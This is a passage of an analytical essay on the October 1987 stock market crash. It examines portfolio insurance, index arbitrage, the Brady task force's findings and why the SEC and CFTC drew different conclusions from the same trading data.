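# The 1987 Crash Investigations and the Attribution of Blame to Automated Systems

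## The October 1987 crash, portfolio insurance and index arbitrage

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. This is still its largest one-day percentage fall. On the two days of the Crash of 1929, it fell 12.8 and 11.7 per cent. Over the four trading days ending on 19 October 1987, the index fell 31 per cent and American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value.

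Many people blamed computers for the crash. Over the previous few years, pension funds had taken up portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a mathematical model set how much stock to hold and falling prices always led to sales. Other firms traded on small gaps between prices in Chicago and New York, sending their orders electronically in baskets of stocks. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) recounts that a week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". The crash seemed to confirm those fears, but whether it did has proved hard to settle. Peter Fortune, an economist who reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in 1993, wrote that he had not found the "smoking gun", and official inquiries into the same trades came to different conclusions.

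### Five trading days

The Dow rose from 777 in August 1982 to a peak of 2,722 in August 1987. By the evening of Tuesday 13 October it had fallen to just over 2,500. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up to investigate the crash, collected transaction records from the exchanges and reconstructed the next five trading days almost minute by minute.

| Day | Change in the Dow, points | Per cent |
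|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 | −3.8 |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 | −2.4 |
| Friday 16 October | −108 | −4.6 |
| Monday 19 October | −508 | −22.6 |
| Tuesday 20 October | +102 | +5.9 |

On the Wednesday morning, the government announced a trade deficit of $15.7 billion for August, about $1.5 billion more than the markets had expected. The dollar fell, and the yield on thirty-year Treasury bonds rose above 10 per cent for the first time in two years. Traders also learned that morning that members of a congressional committee were filing a bill to end the tax advantages of borrowing to finance takeovers, which lowered the prices of shares that investors had bought in the hope of a bid. On Thursday the Dow was down only four points at half past three but lost another 53 in the last half hour. On Friday a storm kept London's markets shut, and in America a batch of index options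 expired, which led options traders to hedge in the futures market.

Sell orders piled up over the weekend. On Monday Tokyo fell 2.5 per cent, London was down 10 per cent by midday, and New York opened with so many sell orders that a large number of stocks began trading late. Prices rallied for about an hour from eleven o'clock, began falling again before noon, and dropped almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter of trading. Volume reached about 604 million shares, more than three times that of an ordinary heavy day.

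Before the opening on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve announced that it was ready to supply the financial system with cash. The Dow rose nearly 200 points in the first hour but lost the entire gain by noon. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended trading in its index futures at 12:15 and resumed just after 1:00. Several large companies then announced that they would buy back their own shares, and the Dow closed higher.

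Over this period, only about 3 per cent of all publicly traded American shares changed hands. All of a company's shares are valued at the latest sale price, so the owners of the other 97 per cent took losses without trading.

### Stocks in New York, futures in Chicago

An index future is a contract whose value follows a stock index. The most important one in 1987 followed the S&P 500, an index of five hundred large American companies. It traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, while the stocks themselves traded mostly in New York. Each contract represented 500 dollars times the index, so with the index at 300, one contract covered 150,000 dollars' worth of stock. The buyer put down only a deposit, called margin, and gained or lost 500 dollars for every point the index moved. This made futures the quick and cheap way to buy or sell "the market" as a whole. The task force estimated that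 the stock represented by a typical day's futures trading in Chicago was worth about twice as much as the stock traded in New York.

The basis is the futures price minus the index. It is normally positive because an investor who buys futures instead of stocks earns interest on the cash until the contract expires but receives no dividends, and interest usually exceeds dividends. The futures price is F = S·e^((r−d)T), where S is the index, r the interest rate, d the dividend yield and T the time to expiry in years. With the index at 300, interest at 7 per cent, dividends at 3 per cent and three months to expiry, F is about 303 and the basis about 3. When the basis is negative, which is unusual, anyone who owns the stocks can sell them, buy futures and keep the same stake in the market for less money.

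Index arbitrage is trading on the gap between the price of a stock-index future and the value of the index. If the future is too expensive relative to the index, the arbitrageur sells it and buys the stocks. If it is too cheap, he buys it and sells the stocks. In an example of Fortune's, a gap of 1.85 index points is worth $925 a contract before costs. The arbitrageur does not need an opinion about where the market is going, but his trades can spread a decline from one market to another. When heavy selling in Chicago pushes the future down, arbitrageurs buy futures there and sell stocks in New York, which pushes stock prices down too. Carlson notes that rules against selling borrowed shares into a falling market made this trade harder for anyone who did not already own the stocks.

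Selling an index requires selling many stocks at nearly the same time. The New York Stock Exchange's Designated Order Turnaround system, or DOT, made this practical. A member firm sent its list of orders over its own line, and DOT routed each one to the place on the trading floor where that stock traded. There it was handled by a specialist, the one dealer the exchange allowed to make a market in that stock. In return for this right, the specialist had to keep trading orderly by buying with his own funds when sellers outnumbered buyers and selling from his own stock when buyers outnumbered sellers. If he did not report a trade within three minutes, the exchange confirmed it to the customer anyway at a reference price, and if no other party took the trade, it went onto the specialist's own account. The orders arrived electronically, but the specialists had limited capital to absorb them. Together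 they had perhaps $3 billion to buy with on the Monday morning of the crash, and about $21 billion of stock traded that day.

The term that causes the most confusion is program trading, which means trading a whole basket of stocks at once. The exchange defined it as an order of a million dollars or more in at least fifteen stocks. Fortune stresses that the term does not mean a computer decided to trade, so a fund manager who personally decides to sell twenty stocks at once for two million dollars has made a program trade.

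### Copying an option by trading

A pension fund that owns a portfolio matching the S&P 500 can limit its losses while keeping most of the gains by buying a put option, which gives it the right to sell at a fixed "exercise price" on a later date. If the index ends above the exercise price, the fund keeps its stock, lets the option lapse and loses only what it paid for the option. If the index ends below, the gain on the option makes up the difference, so the stock and the put together are worth the exercise price. In *An Introduction to Portfolio Insurance*, Abken compares choosing the exercise price to choosing the deductible on an insurance policy. A lower exercise price makes the protection cheaper but leaves the fund to bear more of the first loss.

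The options on sale in 1987 suited pension funds badly. They ran for nine months at most, came in few exercise prices, and included a right to exercise early that the funds had to pay for but didn't need. Rubinstein and Leland, two finance professors at Berkeley, had explained an alternative in *Replicating Options with Positions in Stock and Cash* (1981). They showed that a holding of stock, combined with cash or borrowing, behaves much like an option as long as the holder keeps changing the number of shares as the price moves. Philip Dybvig, in lecture notes on the strategy, credits them with developing portfolio insurance from this idea. Their firm, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein, sold it, and banks, brokers and insurance companies soon offered their own versions.

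A one-day example shows why copying a put works. A share trades at 50 dollars today and will trade at either 52.50 or 47.50 tomorrow, and interest for the day is 1 per cent. (The numbers come from a later article by Fortune, who used them for a call option, the right to buy.) An investor who wants to be sure of at least 48 dollars tomorrow can hold nine-tenths of a share, for 45 dollars, and 5.20 in Treasury bills. If the price rises, the stock will be worth 47.25 and the bills 5.25, for a total of 52.50. If it falls, the stock will be worth 42.75 and the bills 5.25, for a total of 48. These are the same results as owning a whole share and a put, but the investor hasn't bought a put. The protection costs 20 cents, the difference between the 50.20 invested and the price of the share.

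Over many days the right fraction keeps changing. It comes from the option-pricing formula that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973, by which the share of the portfolio that belongs in stocks is

S·N(d1) / (S + P)

Here S is the current price of the index and P the price of a put on it, so S + P is the value of the whole insured portfolio. N( ) is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number inside it is

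d1 = ln(S/B) / (σ√T) + σ√T / 2

where B is the sum that would grow to the exercise price by the expiry date if the fund put it into Treasury bills today, T is again the time left in years, and σ is the volatility of the stock, which nobody can observe and the user has to estimate. Whatever is not in stocks sits in bills.

When S falls and nothing else changes, d1 and N(d1) also fall. Suppose the index and the exercise price are both 100, with a year to run, interest at 6 per cent and volatility at 20 per cent. N(d1) is then 0.66, and an insured portfolio worth 105.2 has 65.5 in stocks. If the index drops to 90, N(d1) falls to 0.45 and the formula gives a stock holding of 40.5. Lower prices have already reduced the old holding to 59, so the fund has to sell another 18.5, nearly a fifth of the portfolio. The task force put the typical figure slightly higher, at more than 20 per cent of the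 portfolio after a 10 per cent fall.

The same example shows a weakness in the method. After the drop, the fund has 98.6, while an index holding with a real put would be worth 99.6. The fund is a dollar short because it held the larger amount of stock all the way down. If the price had fallen to 90 in small steps and the fund had sold stock at each one, the gap would have been far smaller. Rubinstein (1988) wrote in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* that every program of this kind requires low trading costs and continuous prices, and that the crash had undermined both.

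A simpler rule produces the same behaviour without any option theory. Perold and Sharpe (1995), in *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, call it constant-proportion portfolio insurance:

dollars in stocks = m × (assets − floor)

The floor is the value below which the investor does not want to go, and m is a fixed multiplier greater than one. Say the portfolio is worth 100, the floor is 80 and the multiplier is 3. The cushion above the floor is 20, so the investor puts 60 in stocks and 40 in bills. Then stocks fall 10 per cent. The 60 becomes 54, total assets are 94, the cushion is 14, and three times 14 is 42. The investor must sell 12. If the market keeps falling, so does the permitted holding:

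| | Stocks before selling | Assets | Cushion | Stocks allowed | Sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 per cent fall | 54.0 | 94.0 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 12.0 |
| Second 10 per cent fall | 37.8 | 89.8 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |
| Third 10 per cent fall | 26.5 | 86.9 | 6.9 | 20.6 | 5.9 |

The rule does not depend on why prices fell. A fund sells 12 after a fall of this size, whether the cause was bad economic news or selling by other insured funds.

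When insured investors sell stocks, somebody has to buy them. Perold and Sharpe compare insured investors with those who keep a constant mix, such as 60 per cent stocks and 40 per cent bills. If a constant-mix investor starts with a portfolio worth 100 and stocks fall 10 per cent, stocks drop to 57.4 per cent of the portfolio, and the investor buys 2.40 of stock to return to 60 per cent. On these figures, it takes five constant-mix investors to absorb the sales of one insured investor of the same size.

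They also calculate that the floor holds as long as the market falls by less than 1/m, here a third, before the investor can trade. An investor with these settings who did nothing between the evening of 13 October and the evening of the 19th would have finished with 81.4, just above the floor. Selling during those days therefore protected the investor against further falls that might have followed.

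### How automated the selling was

By October 1987, some form of portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of stock. Most of the firms running the strategy, known as portfolio insurers, traded futures rather than stocks because futures were cheaper to trade and several of the larger firms had no authority to trade their clients' stocks.

Portfolio insurers' selling was less automated than the phrase "computer selling" suggests. Computers calculated the right proportion of stock at each level of the market, but Carlson notes that the insurers ran their models only from time to time, because the work was slow and every trade cost money. They then traded in batches. People placed the orders and could decline to. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms describes one client that had followed its adviser's instructions exactly from Wednesday to Friday. Over the weekend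 the adviser told it to sell 70 per cent of its remaining stocks on Monday. The case is extreme, but it shows that the model's output took the form of advice to a client. Another institution, which had been selling futures, decided at about half past ten on the Monday to sell stocks through DOT as well. It sent thirteen batches of just under $100 million each and stopped at around two. Together, the insurers sold only a small fraction of what their formulas dictated. It is hard to tell from the totals how much of that gap was due to reluctance and how much to a lack of buyers.

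Portfolio insurance was mechanical in that its users had decided when they adopted it, months earlier, to sell if stocks fell, and used a model to calculate how much. They did not consider on the day whether stocks had become cheap.

### What "blame" can mean

The claim that portfolio insurance was to blame for the crash can mean at least four different things, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

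The claim that portfolio insurance caused the crash could mean that it triggered the decline. This is the least plausible reading, since the formulas call for selling only after prices have fallen. The news of 14 October is a better candidate for the trigger. A trigger can also be small compared with what follows it, so Fortune treats what set off the crash and why it was so large as separate questions.

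An amplifier is a mechanism that makes a decline larger or faster once something else has started it. Portfolio insurance and index arbitrage are both obvious candidates. According to the cascade theory, falling prices lead portfolio insurers to sell futures, which pushes the futures price below the index. Arbitrageurs then buy the cheap futures and sell stocks, stock prices fall further, and the insurers' models require more sales. Each step is possible, but only evidence can show whether the steps followed one another on 19 October, and how strongly. People can also amplify a decline without using automated systems. For example, a trader who had read about portfolio insurance could work out over the weekend that the insurers would be selling on Monday, and sell before them.

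Lawyers use the but-for test to decide whether an outcome would have happened without a given factor. Applying it to the crash requires specifying the outcome, since without portfolio insurance the market might still have had a bad Monday, but not a fall of 22.6 per cent. It also requires specifying what else would have been different. Without the insurers, there would have been no traders selling to get ahead of them. Part of the earlier rise might not have happened either, since according to the task force, pension funds that adopted the strategy typically put more money into stocks while the market was climbing. Every answer therefore rests on an estimate of how prices would have behaved under conditions that did not occur.

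The but-for test can also fail outright. Suppose, with made-up figures, that specialists and other buyers could have absorbed $5 billion of sudden selling, and that portfolio insurers, mutual funds and frightened individuals each tried to sell $6 billion. The market would still have broken without any one of these groups, so the test would clear each in turn and lead to the absurd conclusion that the crash had no cause. Philosophers and lawyers call this overdetermination, meaning that several factors were each enough, or together more than enough, to produce the result. We should expect it on a day when almost everyone wanted to sell.

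Who acted wrongly is a separate question, and price and volume data cannot settle it. A pension fund that sold to protect its members' savings may have deepened the fall without breaking any rule or neglecting any duty. A broker who sold for his own account ahead of a customer's order did wrong even if his sale did not move the price, and Carlson reports concerns about such trading during the crash. One could also ask whether it was wrong to market a trading rule as insurance when no insurer stood behind it.

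The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees stocks and options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures, each studied the crash, as did the General Accounting Office, which works for Congress. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange appointed a committee of inquiry, and the New York Stock Exchange commissioned a report on program trading from Nicholas Katzenbach, a former Attorney General. The presidential task force, led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady, had sixty days and reported on 8 January 1988. Its members saw their main task as finding out how the initial fall in prices, whatever its cause, turned into the collapse of 19 October.

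## The Brady task force: mechanical selling by a few institutions

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms blamed the scale of the crash on a small number of large institutions that sold mechanically, and on traders who anticipated those sales and sold first. Its staff could trace much of the selling to particular kinds of investor, often to within a half hour, so its account of who sold and when is well supported. But we can't determine from the same records how prices would have moved if those investors had not sold.

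### The inquiry

President Reagan announced the inquiry within days of the crash and signed the order on 5 November. Four others served with Brady, including Howard Stein, who ran the mutual-fund company Dreyfus, and Robert Kirby, a money manager. Robert Glauber of Harvard Business School directed a staff of 44, who worked in two rooms at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to the Los Angeles Times, in *‘Crunching’ the Numbers Key to Brady Mission*, the organisers recruited from Wall Street both for its expertise and to head off criticism. Andy Constan, in *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, recalls that Morgan Stanley sent its head of program trading and Salomon Brothers sent him, then a 23-year-old analyst. Big investment banks dominated trading in both stocks and futures, so some staff were examining markets in which their own employers were leading traders. The published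 report named no firms, and outsiders could not check how those employers had behaved.

The exchanges supplied more than 200 computer tapes of individual trades. Two finance professors at Berkeley, Terry Marsh and Albert Kyle, led a team of four that analysed the tapes with help from two IBM specialists. Traders on the staff taught the team how to spot program trading and large institutional orders in the data, which saved months. Marsh would not tell the Los Angeles Times which clues the team used, so outsiders could not repeat part of the sorting.

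The futures records identified traders much better than the stock records did. Constan remembers that every index futures trade carried the name of the final customer. The stock exchanges recorded only the brokers, so the staff had to identify sellers using DOT records, the accounts of institutions that settled through a central depository, and what large firms told them. For 19 October, the task force could assign 78 per cent of futures sales to a type of trader. Its table of stock sales covers $7.6 billion out of roughly $21 billion and leaves out individuals, institutions that traded less than $10 million that day, and some large trades by brokers.

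Staff also interviewed hundreds of traders and fund managers. The staff could not compel anyone to answer, so they promised anonymity, but people spoke less freely after newspapers printed leaked details about Wells Fargo and Fidelity. By late November the staff could show interviewees their own firms' trades, which one staff member said "makes it a lot harder to lie".

### A mandate to study the machinery

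The order required the task force to recommend ways to keep the markets working and investors confident. With only sixty days, the task force had good reason to concentrate on how the fall became so extreme, but that choice, and the need to make recommendations, biased its answer towards causes a government could address. A government can change the rules for exchanges, clearing houses and large institutions, but it can do very little about millions of people deciding that shares cost too much.

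It also took the original wish to sell as given. The Dow lost 769 points between the evening of 13 October and the evening of the 19th, then settled between 1,900 and 2,000 in late 1987. So 500 to 600 of those points had not come back. The task force noted this and wrote that, ideally, prices would have reached the same level without the violent swings. On that view, mechanical selling explains the speed of the fall and the last 160 to 260 points of it, and something else explains most of the loss. (A crash can also do lasting damage by frightening people, so the division is rough.)

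The task force's survey results were more mixed than its conclusions. The task force sent out 622 questionnaires and got 291 back. Asked what had mattered most on 19 October, respondents gave 69 first-place rankings to technical factors such as portfolio insurance, 69 to psychological factors such as panic, and 34 to economic fundamentals. These are opinions, many from people with a stake in the answer. Still, the task force gave panic only a small part in the sequence of events it described.

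### The chain

The task force's account begins with the trade figures and the takeover bill of 14 October, which it called "triggers" without testing them at length. Falling prices then set off "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by portfolio insurers and by a few mutual funds whose customers were withdrawing money. Hedge funds, investment banks and a few pension and endowment funds expected more of this selling and sold ahead of it. Their sales pushed prices lower and prompted more selling by the insurers and the mutual funds. Index arbitrage transmitted the selling pressure from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

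On Wednesday 14 October, the steps occurred in this order. Between 12:15 and 1:15, portfolio insurers sold futures, the futures price dropped, arbitrageurs sold about $300 million of stock (nearly a quarter of the hour's volume), and the Dow lost 45 points. On Thursday, insurers sold $380 million of futures in the first half hour (over a quarter of all customer trading) and arbitrageurs again sold stocks, but by 3:30 the Dow had recovered almost all of its morning loss. Whether such selling led to a sustained decline depended on whether anyone wanted to buy.

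### The unsold overhang

Portfolio insurers sold about $530 million of futures on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. By then the market had fallen about 10 per cent. The task force applied the typical model's 20 per cent to the lowest estimate of insured stock, $60 billion, and reckoned that at least $12 billion of sales were due by Friday evening. Insurers had made less than $4 billion of them. The task force called the remaining $8 billion or more the overhang. With the higher estimate of $90 billion, the overhang would be $14 billion.

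The weak point is the task force's description of these sales as "dictated". The formulas called for them, but nobody had placed the orders, and there are several reasons to doubt that all of them would have come. Programs varied widely among the seven insured pension funds that described theirs in the survey: after a 10 per cent fall, two would sell half their stock, two would sell about 22 per cent, and three would sell less than 10 per cent. Most of the insured funds that replied had not followed their instructions in full, and some had abandoned their programs.

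Some firms also ran their models only at the end of the day, to avoid paying for trades they might have to reverse an hour later. Their sales on Monday responded to Friday's fall and would have been the same size whether Monday's market dropped 5 per cent or 20. These firms could therefore add a large fixed amount of selling to Monday, but they could not have fed a cascade by selling more as prices fell during the day. The task force did not say how much of the insured money they managed.

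The task force estimated that the formulas called for sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the whole period. Its tables show that insurers sold about $10.5 billion of futures over the five days and at least $3.3 billion of stock, which together equal between just under half and about two-thirds of the estimate.

The client that sold thirteen baskets of stock on the Monday shows how the gap could arise. Financial History (2018), a magazine, identifies it as the General Motors pension fund, whose orders came through Wells Fargo Investment Advisors. Each basket held about two million shares. When the fund stopped at two o'clock, by one account it had another 27 million shares to sell before the close, more than it had already sold. Nobody involved has publicly explained the decision. But somebody was controlling the program, since it stopped halfway through the worst day in the market's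 history and had switched from futures to stocks that morning because futures had become too cheap. "Price-insensitive" therefore describes the formula better than the people using it.

### Monday's sellers

The table gives the task force's figures for four groups on 19 October, in billions of dollars. The stock columns cover only the large institutions in its sample.

| | Futures sold | Futures bought | Stocks sold | Stocks bought |
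|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurers | 4.04 | 0.11 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| Mutual funds | 0.02 | 0.14 | 2.17 | 1.95 |
| Trading-oriented investors | 2.59 | 4.51 | 1.75 | 1.32 |
| Other pension funds | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1.48 |

The trading figures are the inquiry's best evidence for singling out portfolio insurance. Every group sold heavily, but the others bought nearly as much as they sold, or more. Portfolio insurers sold $5.2 billion more than they bought. Their selling was concentrated, with three insurers selling $2.8 billion of the futures and three selling just under $2 billion of stock.

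The task force's best-known figure is that insurers accounted for over 40 per cent of futures volume, excluding the market makers on the Chicago floor. Its tables show that the calculation also leaves out $4.2 billion of sales that the staff could not trace to any kind of trader. If ordinary customers made all of those sales, the insurers' share was 30 per cent. They made 21 per cent of all futures sales. An early account, *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, gives a range of 12 to 24 per cent. Leaving out market makers is reasonable, since they buy and sell all day and end up holding little, but a reader who sees only the "40 per cent" will think the insurers were a larger part of the market than they were.

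The claim about "a few institutions" fits Chicago better than New York. In Chicago, the ten largest sellers of futures made 27 per cent of all sales on Monday, up from about 16 per cent on Thursday. In New York, the ten largest sellers of stock made 15 per cent, up from 11. Whether the portfolio insurers sold enough to cause so large a fall depends on how much prices respond to a given amount of selling, which the task force did not estimate.

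The task force relied on timing instead. From 11:40 until two o'clock on Monday, portfolio insurers sold $1.3 billion of futures and $900 million of stock, and the Dow dropped from 2,140 to 1,950. After two, the General Motors baskets stopped, arbitrage slowed, and the Dow rose for a while. This sequence fits the task force's account well, but fear of a trading halt also gave investors a reason to sell, whether or not they used portfolio insurance. Shortly after one o'clock, a newswire had reported that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission had spoken of a "very temporary" halt, and according to Financial History the Dow fell 112 points in the following hour. The task force mentioned that the last 100 points of the fall to 1,950 came after such reports, but did not try to separate their effect from that of portfolio insurance.

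Selling by portfolio insurers explains the end of the day less well. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a half of futures trading, while insurers sold $660 million of futures. That was less than a third of what they had sold in futures and stocks around midday, though the figure excludes any stock they sold in that period. The task force said the Dow fell because buyers had left the market. That is plausible, but it makes the buyers' absence at least as important as the insurers' selling, and sales figures can't show why buyers stayed away.

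On Tuesday, a suspension of futures trading came close to testing the effect of the insurers' selling. While trading was suspended, most of the insurers could not sell, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. When trading resumed, they went back to selling, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the suspension also took away the cheap futures that had been drawing buyers away from stocks, and it removed from traders' screens a futures price so low that it had been scaring them. Either change could also have produced the rally. *Trading Activity and Price Behavior in the Stock and Stock Index Futures* (Gammill and Marsh, 1988), by two members of the staff, later presented the task force's material more modestly, as "stylized facts" from which economists could start to explain the crash.

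### Arbitrage as the link

Index arbitrageurs sold $1.7 billion of stock on Monday, about 8 per cent of the New York total. The task force described them as a "transmission mechanism" rather than a cause in their own right. It argued that the timing of their trades mattered more than the amount, because arbitrage was heaviest when prices were moving fastest.

That pattern has more than one explanation. Bad news or fear of any kind tends to affect prices first in Chicago, where trading is quicker and cheaper, and this opens a gap between the two prices. Arbitrageurs then trade heavily and stocks fall, but stocks might well have fallen a few minutes later without any arbitrage. The records do not show whether this happened or whether arbitrage brought New York selling that it would otherwise have escaped.

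Arbitrage had also slowed before the steepest part of Monday's fall, because traders no longer trusted DOT to carry out their orders in time. The task force blamed this slowdown too, since it deprived Chicago of a large buyer of futures, and made it part of the case for treating stocks and futures as one market. The two criticisms are consistent, because arbitrage can hurt New York while it operates and still hurt Chicago by stopping. But if arbitrage is blamed both when it happens and when it stops, hardly any pattern of trading could clear it. A cleaner comparison is 26 October, when the Dow fell 157 points with no index arbitrage reported, as the futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), pointed out.

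### Mutual funds

Some of the largest sellers were a few mutual-fund companies, which sold to repay customers rather than to follow a formula. Customers had asked for their money back on Friday and over the weekend, and those who asked on Friday were entitled to that day's closing prices. If a fund then had to sell the stock on Monday for less, its remaining investors bore the loss, so the manager had a strong reason to sell early. On Friday alone, withdrawals at these companies exceeded their stock sales by $750 million.

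In the first half hour of trading on Monday, three fund companies responding to telephone calls from worried customers sold $570 million of stock in New York, about a quarter of everything traded there. They were the largest identified sellers of stock at a time when the New York market was least able to cope. Portfolio insurers sold just under $400 million of futures in the same half hour. One fund company, which Financial History identifies as Fidelity, had already sold about $90 million of American shares in London before New York opened.

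Over the whole day, the three companies sold $913 million more stock than they bought, while the rest of the industry bought $134 million more than it sold. Funds used cash to meet about two-thirds of Monday's withdrawals. The task force found that the three had either used up their bank credit or chosen to sell stock instead of borrowing, so at least some of this selling was a choice. It placed mutual funds beside the insurers in its chain because their selling looked alike in the market. Its category of "mechanical" selling therefore includes sales that involved no machine.

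### Selling ahead of the insurers

By the weekend, traders widely believed that the portfolio insurers had sold less than their models required and would have to sell more, which made it tempting to sell first and buy back at a lower price. The task force gave an example from Tuesday, when one large investor sold 500 futures contracts at an average of 229 and bought them back within forty minutes at an average of 201, for a profit of $7 million.

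Its evidence that this happened on a large scale is weaker than the evidence about the insurers. On Friday, trading-oriented investors sold $1.4 billion of stock and bought $1.1 billion. Constan takes the $300 million difference as a sign of their profit, but it shows only that they sold more than they bought. They may not have bought the stock back yet. On Monday, as the table shows, the group bought $1.5 billion more in futures and stocks together than it sold. Traders who sold at ten and bought at two would still be net buyers for the day if they were also closing positions from Friday. The daily totals therefore don't refute the task force, but they don't support this link either. Showing it would require each firm's trades in order and some evidence of its motives, and the evidence about motives came from confidential interviews.

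If the selling happened as described, whether to attribute it to portfolio insurance depends on the question being asked. Under the but-for test, the sales were an effect of the strategy, because they would not have happened without it. The strategy was also unusually easy to anticipate because its rule was widely known, and an investor who regularly makes large, predictable sales bears some of the cost of being predictable.

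There are three complications. First, traders were also anticipating sales by the mutual funds, and trading records don't show which sellers a given trade was meant to anticipate. Second, traders were acting on a forecast, and the insurers sold much less than their formulas called for. Some of the anticipatory selling may have been a response to insurance sales that never took place, and widespread belief in the overhang could have lowered prices by itself. Third, a trader who sells in the morning and buys back in the afternoon adds nothing to the day's net selling. He makes the fall come earlier, and he may be buying from the insurers when he buys back. He deepens the fall only if his early sales lead others to sell or scare away people who would have bought.

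The traders were responsible for their own sales, even if portfolio insurance gave them the opportunity. The insurers did not tell them to sell, and they could have waited or bought. They chose to bet on a fall and kept the profits. The same sales can count in full as an effect of portfolio insurance and in full as the traders' own doing, but we cannot add them to both groups' totals and present the sum as shares of the blame, because that counts them twice.

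## Why official studies of the same trades disagreed

The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked the same firms for the same records of their October 1987 trades, and within days of each other they released reports that seemed to contradict each other. The SEC's staff found that program selling had made the crash faster and worse. The CFTC's staff found no support for the cascade theory and attributed the crash to a massive change in investors' perceptions. Yet the agencies' numbers were nearly the same. For index arbitrage on 19 October, one counted 37.6 million shares sold and the other 37.5 million. Most of the difference between their conclusions comes from which sales each agency grouped together, what total it compared them with, and how long a period it looked at.

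### One survey, two conclusions

The two staffs sent a joint request to sixteen firms: twelve broker-dealers, three investment managers known for portfolio insurance, and one other manager who had traded heavily in futures on the 19th. Each firm listed its trades, the time it entered each order, and whether the trade was index arbitrage, portfolio insurance or some other program. According to *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*, these sixteen firms did almost all the index arbitrage and customers' portfolio hedging.

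The survey covered other program trading less well, because the staffs had picked firms for their futures business. It left out 18 of the 29 brokers known to do program trading in New York, so its totals for program sales of stock are minimums. The surveyed firms also labelled their own trades and failed to report some of the insurers' futures sales. The CFTC's staff tried to account for the missing sales by adding pension accounts that looked likely to use portfolio insurance. Their "portfolio hedging" category is therefore wider than portfolio insurance, and about a fifth of the futures sales in it on 19 October may have been something else.

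The SEC's staff published its findings in *The October 1987 Market Break* (1988), and the agency's chairman, David Ruder, summarised them for Congress in *Testimony of David S. Ruder* (1988). He said that no single factor explained the crash and that different factors mattered at different hours. In his account, changed views of the economy set off the decline. Institutional stock selling was the main force driving prices down at Monday's opening, while panic and a lack of buyers mattered most in the last hour. Large, rapid institutional sales of stocks and futures made the decline faster and deeper but were not its "sole cause". Ruder also described an effect that a count of trades would not capture. Futures prices far below the index made traders expect more selling, which discouraged institutions from buying and specialists from risking their capital. He called this an "overhang", using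 the word more loosely than the presidential task force had.

The CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October* (1988) concluded that futures-related program trading neither set off the collapse nor was its principal cause. This is compatible with the SEC's finding, because the SEC never called program trading the principal cause, and both staffs traced the start of the decline to investors changing their minds. They differed on whether program trading was an important amplifier once prices were falling. The CFTC's staff closely tested one kind of amplifier, the loop in the cascade theory, and said much less about others.

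### From 6 per cent to 60

Each figure below is a share of stock trading in New York on 19 October. The two figures for program sales between one and two o'clock come from adding up the CFTC's half-hour figures.

| Sales counted | Period | Compared with trading in | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index arbitrage | Whole day | All stocks | 6 |
| Index arbitrage | Whole day | S&P 500 stocks | 9 |
| All program sales | Whole day | All stocks | 14.7 |
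| All program sales | Whole day | S&P 500 stocks | 21 |
| All program sales | 1:00 to 2:00 | All stocks | 26 |
| All program sales | 1:00 to 2:00 | S&P 500 stocks | 42 |
| Arbitrage and portfolio insurance | Three ten-minute intervals in that hour | S&P 500 stocks | Over 60 |

The CFTC stressed the first row and Ruder the later ones. Neither agency miscounted.

How the trades were categorized matters most. The CFTC's staff separated index arbitrage from other program selling, which they described as "not related to futures transactions". The other selling was larger, at nearly 52 million shares, and they gave this as one reason for saying that arbitrage had not dominated the day. Ruder counted at least 39.9 million shares of portfolio insurance and 11.8 million of other programs, which add up to 51.7 million, exactly the CFTC's total. So more than three-quarters of the "other" selling was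 portfolio insurance, the strategy that is supposed to start each round of the cascade. The CFTC staff acknowledged this in the body of their report, but it doesn't appear in the summary or the accompanying news release, and most readers would have read no further than those.

The label is accurate in a narrow sense, since these portfolio insurers sold stock and traded no futures. The CFTC's staff wanted to know whether the futures market had caused the damage. If an insurer could sell 40 million shares without trading futures, then banning futures would not have stopped insurers from selling. This is a fair defence of futures, but not of portfolio insurance.

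The CFTC's staff also overstated the contrast. They wrote that other program selling exceeded arbitrage in every half hour after ten o'clock, but by their own tables this was true only from 10:30. Between 10:00 and 10:30, arbitrageurs sold 7.5 million shares, and the figures for the rest of the day imply that other program selling was at most about a million shares.

The right total to compare program trades with depends on the question. A specialist in a large company's stock had to handle the orders for that stock, and trading in hundreds of small companies did not reduce his load. To judge the strain on him, trading in S&P 500 stocks is the better comparison, because the baskets consisted mainly of those stocks. To measure how much of the day's selling came from programs, the whole market is the right comparison. The task force put arbitrage at about 8 per cent of the day's trading by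 value but 6 per cent by number of shares, because shares in the arbitrage baskets cost more than the average share. The CFTC's staff used the number of shares because they thought the dollar values firms had reported were imprecise.

Figures for short periods can show moments when sellers overwhelmed buyers, which a daily average hides. But a New York trading day has 39 ten-minute intervals, and anyone who searches them all afterwards will find a few with extreme values. If trading was even through the hour from one to two, three intervals with program sales above 60 per cent imply that the other three averaged less than 25. A more serious difficulty for the SEC is that prices fell faster late in the day than in this hour, yet program sales between 3:00 and 3:30 were only about 15 per cent of trading in S&P 500 stocks.

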